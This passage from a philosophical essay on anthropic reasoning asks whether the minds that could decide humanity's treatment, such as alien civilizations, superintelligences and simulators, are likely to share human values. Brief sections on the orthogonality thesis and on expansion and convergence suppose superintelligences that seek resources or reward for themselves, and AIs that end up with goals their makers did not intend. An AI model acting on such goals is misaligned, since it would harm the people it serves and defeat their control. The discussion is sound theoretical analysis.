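He also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gives SSA a 10 percent chance would keep some confidence in the smaller universe, particularly if experiments had begun to support it. We can hedge in the same way at step 2. If I trust the two rules equally and average their answers in the two-world example, the expected share of minds like mine is about 49 percent, almost the same as where I began. Carlsmith warns that averaging may be too simple a way to handle this kind of uncertainty.

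When SIA is used to predict other minds, one very populous hypothesis can determine the answer. Add a world C to the first example, with a billion minds, of which a million are like mine, and give it a prior probability of 1 percent. Under SSA, the expected share of minds like mine stays at about 82 percent. Under SIA, C becomes about 95 percent likely, and the expected share falls from 17 percent to less than 1 percent. If all the billion minds in C were like mine, the expected share under SIA would be close to 100 percent. Carlsmith compares this weakness to Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins an argument by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

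The problem is worse if the world is infinite. On what Carlsmith considers the best version of SIA, a person becomes certain that infinitely many observers share her situation, but she can't tell which infinite world she is in. In his example, God tosses a coin and creates an endless line of people. If it lands heads, one person in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. If it lands tails, everyone gets red. You find that yours is red and want to know how the coin landed. SIA's formula gives no answer, because there are infinitely many red jackets in either case, yet step 2 requires an answer to this sort of question. SSA's formula also fails, because it divides infinity by infinity. Its defenders can try using the share of red jackets within a larger and larger region of space, but the result can depend on how the people are arranged.

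### Ordinary updating

Neither rule looks like the reasoning people use elsewhere, which raises the question of whether anthropic evidence needs a special rule at all. Olum considers two experiments on volunteers who wait in separate rooms. In both, a coin toss decides whether the experimenter uses ten subjects or 1,000. In the first experiment, she picks all of them at random from a very large pool. If you are picked, you should be about 99 percent confident that she needed 1,000, because you were 100 times more likely to be picked in that case. In the second, she will use you whatever the coin shows, so your taking part is no evidence of how many subjects she needed.

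Olum thinks coming into existence is like the first experiment. In the second, you have a privilege that most of the other subjects in a group of 1,000 can't share, and he sees no reason to think the universe had to contain you in particular. A defender of SSA can reply that nobody was waiting in a pool before being born.

Carlsmith supports Olum's side with two cases adapted from the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one with a red jacket and nine with blue ones, and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he kills the nine, and if it lands tails, he kills the one. SIA and SSA both give a survivor a 10 percent chance that her jacket is red. In the second case, God tosses the coin first and creates only the people who would have survived. SIA still gives 10 percent, but SSA gives 50. It is hard to see why a living person's estimate should depend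 on whether the others died or never existed.

Armstrong has since generalized the idea, arguing that where nobody else has exactly your evidence, anthropic updating is just ordinary Bayesian updating and gives the same results as SIA. Suppose you walk through a wood by one of two roads, knowing that one may have a booby trap. If you arrive safely, you infer that any trap was on the other road. You would reason the same way about a roadblock, or about a stretch of pink paint that you would have remembered, so it makes no difference that the trap would have killed you.

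If at most one mind has your exact evidence, the expected number of such minds equals the probability that one exists. Weighting a hypothesis by that number, as SIA does, is therefore the same as ordinary conditioning on the existence of such a mind. The statistician Radford Neal built a rival to both SIA and SSA on similar grounds. Brewer and colleagues think that conditioning only on existence leads to overestimates of the universe's population, so their method also includes the chance of selection and gives the share of minds that have your evidence.

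Reason may not compel everyone to accept the same answer to the dispute over that extra factor. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that if rules like SSA depend on what feels right, people should be cautious about using them to make strong claims about reality. It exempts everyday cases, such as a driver who treats herself as a random sample of the drivers on a motorway. Step 2 is very different from the motorway case because nobody has counted the minds.

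Armstrong's claim also doesn't imply that SIA always favours crowded worlds. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and you think it equally likely that all of them have life or that only a single random one does. Finding life on your own planet favours the first hypothesis by a trillion to one. But if you thought each planet independently had a 50 percent chance of life, finding it on yours would leave the chance for every other planet at 50 percent. Likewise, if each civilization independently develops a disposition to spare the weak, with a probability you already know, you learn nothing about whether a decider's civilization has it by finding it in your own.

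## Which minds one is typical of

Step 1 is to reason as if my mind were a random draw from all minds, but it doesn't specify what counts as a mind. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), what I count as a mind determines my reference class, which can change the answer to a factual question by a factor of a thousand.

Suppose I think two futures are equally likely. Future A contains 100 billion humans and nobody else. Future B contains the same number of humans and 100 trillion digital minds. I know that I am human. If my reference class includes digital minds, a random member of it is certain to be human in future A but has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human in future B, so SSA favours A by about 1,000 to 1. If the class excludes them, a random member is human in both futures, and SSA favours neither. The self-indication assumption (SIA) compares how many minds are in my situation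 in each future. That number is the same in both, so SIA favours neither, whether or not my reference class includes digital minds.

Neither choice of class helps much with step 2. With the wide class, the expected share of minds like mine rises from 50 to 99.9 percent, but only because I have become almost certain that digital minds will never exist. With the narrow class, I am typical of humans, but I can infer nothing from that about a digital decider.

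Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers this dependence the biggest problem with the doomsday argument. If great apes belong in the class only when they are intelligent enough, research into ape language should change our estimate of humanity's chances of settling the galaxy. Counting communities instead of individuals can reverse the argument. The past had many separate intellectual communities, and a collapse of civilization would produce many again, whereas a civilization that settled the galaxy would probably stay in contact and remain a single community. A typical community would then be more likely to find itself in a history without a collapse.

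Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, which many people are willing to leave to individual judgment. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgment about who counts. If I am undecided about whether digital minds count and average the two answers from SSA, my probability for future A rises from 50 percent to about 75 percent, although I have learned nothing about which future is more likely.

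Which unit to count can also depend on who is asking. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) imagine equal numbers of small civilizations, with 1,000 citizens each, and large ones, with 1,000,000. Each has one astronomer, whose measurement will reveal her civilization's size. Before measuring, the astronomer should give her civilization a 50 percent chance of being large, but an ordinary citizen should give hers 99.9 percent. They have different information because each knows her own role. So if civilizations decide how to treat weaker parties, a forecast based on the typical citizen may be wrong about the typical decider.

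### Was anyone selected?

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists Hartle and Srednicki object to the random draw itself. They compare two theories of how intelligent life develops. Under the first, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, while under the second, Jupiter has none. They think it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans atypical of intelligent beings in the solar system.

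*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) gives a version of this case in which Jovians have a 50 percent chance of existing and would number a trillion. Hartle and Srednicki give the human population as 6.57 billion. If Jovians exist, a random draw from both populations has only about a 0.65 percent chance of being human. SSA would therefore lower the probability of Jovians from 50 percent to about 0.65 percent without any observation of Jupiter.

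Hartle and Srednicki calculate the odds differently. We have counted the humans but not the Jovians, so they consider only how probable each theory makes the observed number of humans, summing the probabilities over all possible numbers of Jovians. If both theories make the observed number of humans equally probable, the odds don't change. They think the extra factor for being human would be justified only if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found it to be human. Assuming that this has happened is what they call the selection fallacy. They also note that in 1698 Christiaan Huygens took the Earth to be typical and inferred that the other planets had inhabitants and a liquid like water.

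Garriga and Vilenkin defend the principle of mediocrity, that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. If everyone in a class bets this way, more of them win than lose. They add that the principle need not rule out Jovians, because a theory with a low likelihood may have a high prior. If we accept SIA, the Jovian theory's larger population gives it an initial advantage of about 153 to 1, which exactly cancels the penalty for our being human. This avoids the absurd result, but the final probability is the same as if we had never treated ourselves as a random draw.

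*Typicality Defended* (Page 2007) argues that Hartle and Srednicki misdescribe the evidence by replacing "we observe this" with the weaker statement "someone observes this". Page imagines 1,000 regions with one observer each, of whom one sees a first set of data and 999 see a second. Someone is certain to see each set, so the probabilities that someone sees them add up to 2. But an individual observer sees only one set, and her probabilities of seeing the first (0.1 percent) and the second (99.9 percent) add up to 1.

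The difference matters in a model that Hartle and Srednicki use, in which the universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with a 10 percent chance of containing observers, and we see red. Under one theory every cycle is red, and under the other only 100 are. The chance that someone sees red is more than 99.99 percent under either theory, so Hartle and Srednicki would treat the two as almost equally supported. Page would favour the all-red theory by 10 to 1. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* also rejects Hartle and Srednicki's formula, on the grounds that it can make the probabilities of our seeing red and our seeing blue add up to more than 1.

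Page's argument is stronger, because in a large enough universe someone makes nearly every observation, so Hartle and Srednicki's method would leave us almost no way to learn from ours. He agrees with them that no physical process selected us, and that a theory can be true even if it makes us untypical. But Page's reference class includes all conscious perceptions, so if Jovians are conscious, our being human still counts against their existence unless the theory that predicts them has a high enough prior.

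Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the puzzles of anthropic reasoning are not really about observers. He starts with Leslie's thought experiment, in which three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 others receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know the century, you should bet on the later one. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and 5,000 in another. If you are holding one of the balls, you should bet that it came from the larger group. He concludes that the puzzles arise because nobody has specified how the person or ball was selected, and that statisticians already know that different ways of sampling require different corrections.

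He illustrates this with a forest that contains either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, with equal probability. If someone was certain to show you a wolf in either case, seeing one leaves the chance of each pack at 50 percent. If the forest instead contains both packs and you spot a wolf at random, the chance that it belongs to the larger pack is two thirds.

Burock is right that the word "observer" isn't enough to justify a rule like SSA. But his first forest gives 50 percent only because he stipulates that you would have seen a wolf either way. Defenders of SSA and SIA disagree about whether you would have existed either way, so the wolf example doesn't settle their dispute. Burock also says that anyone who gives observers a special role must treat them as metaphysically special. A more modest reason for giving them that role is that you can reason only from your own evidence. That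 explains why you start from your own case, but not which population you are a sample of.

### Testing whether we are typical

Hartle and Srednicki claim that we have no evidence of being typical. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that anyone can gather such evidence in a few minutes by comparing her own traits with the distribution of those traits among people worldwide. This works for humans because we have statistics about them. The paper relies on a thought experiment to extend the conclusion to observers on other planets.

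Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose treating typicality as a hypothesis to be tested. A physical theory describes what the universe contains, but if many observers have the same data as us, it doesn't determine which of them we are. They therefore add a second assumption, called a xerographic distribution, which gives the probability that we are any particular one of them. Observations then test the theory and the distribution together. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) describes a version with a third component, a choice of which facts to take as given.

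In the model with 100 red cycles out of 1,000, we have a 10 percent chance of seeing red if we are typical of all observers, and a 100 percent chance if we are typical only of those who see red. Seeing red therefore favours the second assumption by about 10 to 1. Srednicki and Hartle call this success trivial because the assumption already includes the observation. They give more weight to predicting new data.

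The main example is the Boltzmann brain, a brain that random fluctuations assemble in otherwise empty space, complete with false memories. In some cosmological theories, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same memories. If we are typical of everyone with our memories, we are then almost certainly Boltzmann brains and should expect our experience to become disordered. If we instead assume that we are atypical and live fairly soon after a Big Bang, we can expect the world to go on behaving normally, and each time it does, we gain some support for that assumption.

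This proposal makes step 1 a claim that evidence could support or undermine, but no such evidence is available for deciders. A person who assumes that she is typical of deciders in how she treats the weak will make different predictions from a person who assumes that she is not, but only about encounters that no human has had. Until someone has such an encounter, each can only keep her initial probability.

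### Animals, superintelligence and missing empires

Humans don't appear to be typical even of the conscious beings on Earth. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, points out that animals greatly outnumber us and that many of them probably have some degree of consciousness. If they belong in the reference class, then under SSA my being human is evidence that they aren't conscious. Neal gives an extreme version, in which a person who uses SSA should reduce the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of about a billion trillion, because bacteria outnumber humans by that much. Few people believe that bacteria are intelligent, but nobody reaches that conclusion from the fact that they are human themselves.

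Pereira keeps animals in the reference class but weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so a moment of human experience counts for more than a moment of a mouse's. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. If there were 1,000 animals for every human, and each had one ten-thousandth as much consciousness as a human, humans would make up 0.1 percent of the minds but 91 percent of the consciousness. Pereira suggests that integrated information theory, which assigns a number to how conscious a system is, might provide the measure of a mind's size.

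He then considers minds larger than ours. If humans create one superintelligence, he argues, many will probably follow, and together they would account for most of the consciousness that ever exists. A random sample of consciousness would then probably belong to one of them. Since our consciousness is human, he concludes that superintelligences probably don't account for most consciousness and that we will probably not create any.

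If we grant SSA and the weighting, superintelligence does become less likely, for the same reason that SSA favoured future A. But the argument mainly counts against a future full of conscious superintelligences. Suppose I give equal probability to three futures: one without superintelligence, one in which conscious superintelligences have 99.9 percent of all consciousness, and one with superintelligences that are not conscious. Under Pereira's rule, the second falls to about 0.05 percent and the others rise to about 50 percent each, so the chance of superintelligence falls only from 67 to 50 percent. Pereira considers the objection that machines can't be conscious, but replies that his premises need only be plausible to make superintelligence less likely. However, a superintelligence without consciousness could still decide how humans are treated, and we can't infer from the argument what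 it would do.

The weighting is harder to defend. Pereira introduces it because humans would otherwise be untypical, and admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to outweigh all the others. So he has assumed that humans are typical without finding evidence for it. Someone who accepts SIA would not draw his conclusion, because all three futures could contain the same number of people in her situation.

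In 2004 Olum described a similar conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation. If even a small fraction of civilizations spread across their galaxies, most observers should belong to one of those, yet we don't appear to. Suppose a civilization on one planet has 10 billion members, a galactic one has 10 billion such planets, and one civilization in a million becomes galactic. Only about one observer in 10,000 would then live in a civilization like ours. Someone who trusts SSA has to conclude that galactic civilizations are much rarer than this, that she belongs to one without knowing it, or that something is wrong with her reference class.

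Neal sees no conflict, because the chance that someone like me exists, in a species that has not settled its galaxy, depends on how often species reach our stage and not on what they do afterwards. But then my existence is no evidence about how many galactic civilizations there are, or about whether nearly all minds live in them. If I avoid Olum's conflict this way, I lose SSA's reason for thinking that minds in my situation make up a large share of the total.

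### Reasoning without a reference class

Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses no reference class. A reasoner takes everything they know, including all their memories, and asks how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. They ignore the further fact that they are that person.

In one of his examples, you are one of between 1 and 20 volunteers in an experiment, with every number equally likely beforehand. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you took into account only that some volunteer got this sequence, 20 volunteers would become about seven times as probable as one. But you also know your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that some volunteer has all these characteristics and gets this sequence is almost exactly proportional to the number of volunteers, so having 20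 volunteers becomes 20 times as probable as having one.

Like SIA, the method favours neither future A nor future B, since a person with my memories is equally likely to exist in both.

To test rules like these, Neal imagines companion observers, who have the same information as us and should therefore reach the same conclusions. He uses a theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Say this region contains a tenth of the stars, and the rival theory is that such planets form everywhere. We find that the Sun is inside the region. Now suppose that intelligent beings also live in the atmosphere of every star, including ours, and that they share all their knowledge with us. If both theories were equally likely at first, SSA gives these odds for the narrow-region theory:

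| Reference class | Humans' odds | Star-beings' odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Own kind only** | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| **Both kinds, with few star-beings** | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| **Both kinds, with very many star-beings** | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If each companion counts only its own kind, the companions disagree despite having the same evidence. They can agree by using a reference class that includes both kinds, but then a conclusion about planets depends on how many beings live in stars. Under SIA or Neal's method, the odds are 1 to 1 in every row.

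The test restricts the choice of reference class but, as Neal acknowledges, doesn't refute SSA. If humans and digital minds could share all their evidence, they would have to belong to the same class to agree. I could then no longer make myself typical by excluding minds unlike mine, which may be the ones that decide how I am treated.

### Infinite populations

Neal's method works only if the universe is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate of me. He estimates that a brain could hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe would contain at most about 10 to the power of 42 observers even if every star had inhabited planets. A duplicate is therefore extremely unlikely in any universe of a remotely similar size. But in an infinite universe with enough variety, someone with my memories is certain to exist under almost any theory, so this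 person's existence no longer favours one theory over another.

In an infinite population, the share of minds like mine can depend on how one counts over time as well as on how people are arranged in space. Giving the share a definite value requires a measure, which is a rule for comparing infinite quantities. Suppose the universe keeps producing new regions, ten times as many in each age as in the one before. Every region produces one mind like mine in its first age and one very different mind in its second. If I follow each region through its whole history, half of all minds are like mine. I can also count the same minds by date, taking all that have existed up to a given date and then moving that date later and later. The share then approaches 91 percent, because at any date most regions are too young to have produced their second mind.

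Cosmologists face this difficulty in theories of eternal inflation, in which space expands forever and keeps producing new regions. Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge that the fractions they use depend on how one cuts off the infinite count. Srednicki and Hartle hope to get the measure from a deeper physical theory, but point out that we would still have to choose a xerographic distribution, since a rule for counting observers doesn't determine which of them we are.

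Someone who cares only about the minds that decide her treatment can avoid part of the problem. If no influence travels faster than light, only a finite region of space contains civilizations that could reach her by a given date, so the share of those civilizations that resemble her has a definite value even if the universe is infinite. But this reasoning doesn't cover a simulator, who may be outside the space she observes.

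## Whether minds with power over others resemble the rest

According to step 3, the minds that could decide my treatment come from the same population as me. Even if that is true and I am typical of that population, the deciders may not be, because they are the members who gained power, and some kinds of mind may gain power more often than others. Professional basketball players also come from the general population, but a person of average height would be wrong to infer that most of them are about her height.

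### Weighting by power

Let *p* be the share of all minds that have some trait *T*. Let *a* be the chance that a mind with *T* gains power over others, and *b* the chance that a mind without it does. Then:

share of deciders with *T* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 800 out of 1,000 minds would spare the weak. If one in 100 of these gains power, compared with one in ten of the rest, there will be 8 deciders who would spare the weak and 20 who would not. Only about 29 percent of deciders would then spare the weak, compared with 80 percent of all minds. If the two rates are swapped, 80 of the 82 deciders would spare the weak, or about 98 percent.

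The share of deciders that would spare the weak depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Among all 1,000 minds, the odds that a mind would spare the weak are 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the odds among deciders. So most deciders would spare the weak as long as minds with that trait gain power more than a quarter as often as minds without it.

Selection can happen in several stages, and the ratios for each stage multiply. Oesterheld mentions that some civilizations may destroy themselves before they can affect much of the universe, and that others may choose not to settle space. Suppose 80 percent of civilizations would spare the weak, and these are twice as likely as the rest to survive but only a fifth as likely to expand. The combined ratio is 2/5, so about 62 percent of deciders would spare the weak.

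Nobody knows the real ratio, and this uncertainty weakens the inference even if high and low ratios are equally likely. If I think ratios of 1/10 and 10 are equally likely, the expected share of deciders who would spare the weak is the average of 29 and 98 percent, or about 63 percent. If the two possibilities are 1/1,000 and 1,000, the expected share is about 50 percent, and knowing that 80 percent of all minds have the trait gives me almost no information about deciders.

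My own case is still some evidence about minds with power. With a uniform prior over the share of minds that would spare the weak, finding that trait in myself raised the expected share from 50 to 67 percent. If such minds gain power a tenth as often as others, the same finding raises the expected share among those with power from about 17 to about 27 percent. A person who didn't correct for this would overestimate that share by about 40 percentage points.

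Selection matters much less if nearly everyone gains power eventually. If 80 out of 100 civilizations would spare the weak and 90 become deciders, at least 70 of those 90, or 78 percent, would spare the weak, even if all 10 left out would have done so too. If only a few minds ever gain power, they could be very unusual. Oesterheld points out that the average computer user in 1970 was very unlike the average person, because operating a computer took special skills, and that the difference shrank as computers spread. His point is about the first people to accept superrationality, but the same could be true of power.

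### Intelligence and goals

Gaining power probably takes intelligence, but highly intelligent minds might not see that it is wrong to exploit the weak. Bostrom has defended the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If it is correct, an extremely intelligent mind could want almost anything.

Oesterheld defends a similar claim about decision theories, which cover how agents should achieve their goals but not which goals they should have. He imagines 20 pure sadists playing the donation game for hours of torturing a slave instead of dollars. With the stakes otherwise the same, they get 100 hours in total if they all defect and 760 if they all cooperate. Sadists who reason superrationally will therefore cooperate, and their victims will suffer more than seven times as long. So deciders could cooperate perfectly with one another and still treat everyone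 else terribly.

Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, believe that any rational agent who investigates morality will arrive at the same truths. Oesterheld sees no sign of such convergence among people who share a view of decision theory. His example is the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have considerably different values. Two people are not much evidence, but even agreement about morality would not guarantee good conduct. Bostrom expects superintelligences to respect a cosmic host's norms when doing so is prudent. When the reasons are purely moral, he thinks their compliance may depend on whether they have moral motives.

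The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that cruel minds are common or that they gain power more easily. Oesterheld expects values and decision procedures to be somewhat correlated in practice. The thesis removes one reason for thinking that the ratio of *a* to *b* favours kindness, but to conclude that the ratio favours cruelty, we would need to know how minds gain power.

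### Selection for expansion

One way to gain power over others is to spread. If 99 civilizations each stay in one star system and another takes over 1,000, the expansionist civilization has 91 percent of the occupied systems, although it is only 1 percent of the civilizations. The nearest occupied system therefore probably doesn't belong to a typical civilization.

The futurists Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that even a civilization that mostly opposes expansion may be unable to prevent it. Once travel requires few enough resources, a small dissenting group can launch its own mission. The settlers would then be the people who most wanted to expand.

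Some goals also give a mind more reason to keep expanding. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. He calls such goals resource-satiable, and the paperclip-maker that would accept half the universe has one too. A mind with resource-hungry goals would still have a strong reason to take another planet long after a more easily satisfied mind had stopped, so minds with power over others may be greedier than minds in general.

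But a civilization can want to expand without wanting to harm others. It might expand to keep a dangerous rival out, and it would lose little by going around inhabited planets. Large projects also require cooperation, so civilizations that cannot restrain their members may never expand far. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has questioned whether most minds would seek power. He modelled agents with randomly drawn preferences and found only modest tendencies, such as keeping future choices open. This is weak reassurance about the minds that decide how others are treated, though, because a few minds that do seek power could end up with most of it.

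### What evolution might make common

Oesterheld expects other minds to resemble ours mainly because almost all of them probably evolved or descend from minds that did. He suggests starting with human values and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would favour each of them on other planets. A value that depends on an accident of human history is probably rare elsewhere. Few extraterrestrials will care about the Bible or the United States, for example, but many will probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents.

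This is a better argument than generalizing from myself alone, because it includes a cause that might produce the same trait elsewhere, which Hyslop and Jackson's defence of analogy needed. But it is easy to invent an evolutionary explanation for any human trait, and Oesterheld warns against using such explanations to assume that human practices are universal.

The kind of concern that evolution makes likely may also not extend to agents who can't reciprocate. Oesterheld gives innocent agents who can reciprocate as an example of those whose preferences many extraterrestrials would want to satisfy. In the opening example, civilization A can do nothing for B in return, so B might have this sort of concern and still destroy A.

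Even a value that every species shares can lead them to treat each other badly. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence that wants high reward for itself gains little if humans build another that wants high reward for itself. The two have the same kind of goal but different beneficiaries. Loyalty to one's own kind works the same way. If evolution gives this loyalty to every intelligent species, a mind from another species that decides how humans are treated will have it too, but humans will be outsiders to that mind.

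Oesterheld's best evidence about how people value distant societies comes from research by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues. They asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalization of marijuana or successful action on climate change. The only consistent predictor of whether people supported a change was whether they expected it to make society more caring and moral. Oesterheld regards these results as tentative and notes that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim may have very different ideas of benevolence.

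People may also care about benevolence in the abstract without giving up much for it. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give relatively little to charity. A powerful mind that approved of kindness in distant galaxies might feel differently if it wanted planets that a weaker civilization occupied.

Evolution may also have shaped a decider's ancestors but not the decider itself. Oesterheld expects many long-lived civilizations to build artificial superintelligence eventually, and its values may differ from its makers' because it is hard to program a machine to pursue one's goals.

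### Convergence among the powerful

If minds with power over others start out different, they could still become alike later. Bostrom describes two main ways the members of a cosmic host might converge, though he also allows that they might remain in conflict.

Minds with power over others might come to have similar values because they develop under similar conditions. Advanced societies may have AI advisers and reliable ways of redesigning themselves, which could draw them towards the same values. Human societies have not converged much so far, but Bostrom does not consider this strong evidence against future convergence, because these technologies would be new. He also raises the possibility that almost all civilizations that fail to give an AI the goals they intended will fail in the same direction, and so produce AIs with similar goals.

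Alternatively, they might coordinate despite having different values. Members could develop norms when they meet, as human groups do, or model each other's choices and adjust their own if they never meet. Even enemies might prefer a common norm, just as two countries at war might both wish that someone could force them to stop.

Both routes would make deciders more like one another, but step 4 requires them to be like me. If AIs everywhere turned out wrong in the same way, deciders would be very similar, but none of them might share human values. Their common norms also might not reflect what most of them want. Bostrom suggests that norms could give more weight to members with more resources or power. In the example with 100 civilizations, the 99 small ones would easily win if each civilization had one vote, but they would have only 9 percent of the vote if votes were proportional to star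 systems.

Critics of the cosmic host idea have questioned whether minds elsewhere would be rational in the sense it requires, have stable preferences about distant places, and be able to coordinate across them. The idea depends on all three assumptions. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in three. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver doubts that evolution tends to produce humanlike intelligence. Octopuses, for instance, have dexterous limbs but have never developed humanlike technology.

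Coordination is the most doubtful of the three. Messages between distant civilizations could take thousands of years, which makes bargaining and enforcement difficult. Civilizations could avoid the delay by modelling each other, but this kind of coordination requires deciders to reason alike, so it can't be used to show that they do.

Some critics also argue that advanced civilizations might leave others alone, either by hibernating until the universe is colder and computation is more efficient, or by avoiding contact to preserve the diversity of life. If many do, there may be no cosmic order for the rest to follow. But a civilization that never affects anyone is not a decider, so the more civilizations withdraw, the more the deciders will be those that chose to spread or interfere. These criticisms give us a reason to doubt that deciders have converged on human values, and some reason to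 worry about which civilizations end up with power over others, but they don't establish that deciders would mistreat us.

### Why consciousness is a different case

Typicality can support some conclusions about powerful minds without supporting any about their values. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we should assume by default that behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and define these terms without assuming that the species has any experiences.

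Their argument has three main premises:

- Behaviourally sophisticated species have evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe. This is only about one species per billion galaxies.
- Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that humans are not specially privileged among these species in being conscious.
- If some of these species are conscious and others are not, we should expect some other important difference between them.

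The second premise rules out the idea that humans are among a tiny conscious minority. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 percent of sophisticated species were, but less lucky if 20 percent were. The third premise extends the conclusion to any sophisticated alien species that shows no sign of an important deficit, such as an inability to learn flexibly.

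The choice of reference class matters here too. Suppose either 2 percent or all of the behaviourally sophisticated species are conscious. If I treat humanity as a random draw from all these species, finding that we are conscious favours the second hypothesis by 50 to 1. If I treat it as a draw from only the conscious ones, we were certain to be conscious on either hypothesis, so I learn nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that behaviour alone can define the class. They would not use a class such as things that contain carbon, because we already know that humans are conscious and lumps of coal are not.

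They also restrict the argument to a few special properties. Otherwise, a person with ten fingers could argue that we should expect boulders to have ten fingers too. Consciousness qualifies because it is so important and striking. Someone might say the same of kindness, and argue that humans would be suspiciously lucky to be among the few sophisticated species that spare the weak.

This version of the argument is much weaker. We have direct experience of being conscious, but it isn't clear that humans as a species would spare the weak, and individual humans differ in how they treat others. The third premise is also harder to defend for values than for consciousness. If two equally sophisticated species differ in consciousness, we can reasonably expect some other important difference between them. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, two species could have the same abilities and want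 different things.

Selection by power also threatens the argument about consciousness less than the one about values. Deciders would almost certainly be behaviourally sophisticated, since they need to pursue complex goals to gain and use their power. If all behaviourally sophisticated species are conscious, it makes no difference which of them gain power, because when *p* is 100 percent the formula gives 100 percent whatever the ratio. For values, *p* could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and the ratio can change the result greatly.

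The argument has limits even for consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend their default assumption of consciousness to machines whose apparent signs of it come from imitating conscious beings for an audience. They think this describes many current AI systems, though they would not expect it of most alien technology. Pober and Schwitzgebel also distinguish consciousness of any sort from humanlike consciousness, which may require a brain very much like ours. A decider might therefore be conscious without ever having felt anything like pity.

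## What simulators would be like

A simulator could alter the surroundings of the minds it runs, edit their memories or switch them off, so it would have more power over them than any conqueror has over a planet. Nobody has detected a simulator, and the main reason to think we might have one is an argument Bostrom published in 2003 about how many minds live in simulations. Assumptions about the simulators' character need support beyond that argument.

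### The simulation argument

Bostrom assumes that simulated people can be conscious in the way we are, and that a technologically mature civilization would have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors many times over. Carlsmith reports Bostrom's estimates that simulating human history would take at most about a trillion trillion trillion operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform a million times as many every second. The simulation could need so few operations because it would leave out whatever nobody was looking at, such as the inside of the Earth and the details of distant stars.

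Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilizations use much of their computing power to simulate their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He gets there with a formula. Let *m* be the share of civilizations that mature, *r* the share of mature ones that run ancestor simulations, and *S* the average number that each of those runs. If every history, original or simulated, contains the same number of people, then:

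share of people in simulations = *mrS* / (*mrS* + 1)

If 10 percent of civilizations mature (*m*), 1 percent of those run simulations (*r*), and each of these runs a million (*S*), there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original one (0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000). In that case, 99.9 percent of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Because *S* could be so large, the share stays high unless *m* or *r* is close to zero.

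The formula can fail if histories differ in population. In Carlsmith's example, one civilization has 10 people before it matures and later runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each, while another has a billion people and runs none. The formula gives the share of people in simulations as 99.8 percent, but the true share is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged this problem in 2011 and proposed fixes.

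The last step uses Bostrom's indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing about our experiences makes us more likely or less likely than the others to be simulated, our confidence that we live in one should also be *x*. Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence about evenly among the three alternatives, and he later put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent.

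### If the simulators are strangers

The formula counts simulations regardless of who runs them or how they treat the people inside. The idea that simulators resemble us comes from the phrase "ancestor simulation". If we are in a simulation that a civilization runs of its ancestors, our simulators descend from people like us, though their values may have changed since.

But simulators could also be unlike the people they simulate. Carlsmith imagines a government that plans to simulate a billion civilizations of squid people and no humans. He suspects it would be a mistake to conclude that you are not in a simulation because you have hands rather than tentacles. Lions might have simulated a billion civilizations of humans, each of which wrongly expects to simulate squid. Before you look at your hands, you have no reason to think that humans are more likely to be at the top of such a chain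 than in the middle, and there are a billion times as many places in the middle. He admits that many people find this counterintuitive.

If Carlsmith is right, the argument covers many more simulations than Bostrom's version, but it becomes less useful for predicting how simulators will treat us. For example, lions that simulate humans might have nothing in common with humans except the ability to build computers.

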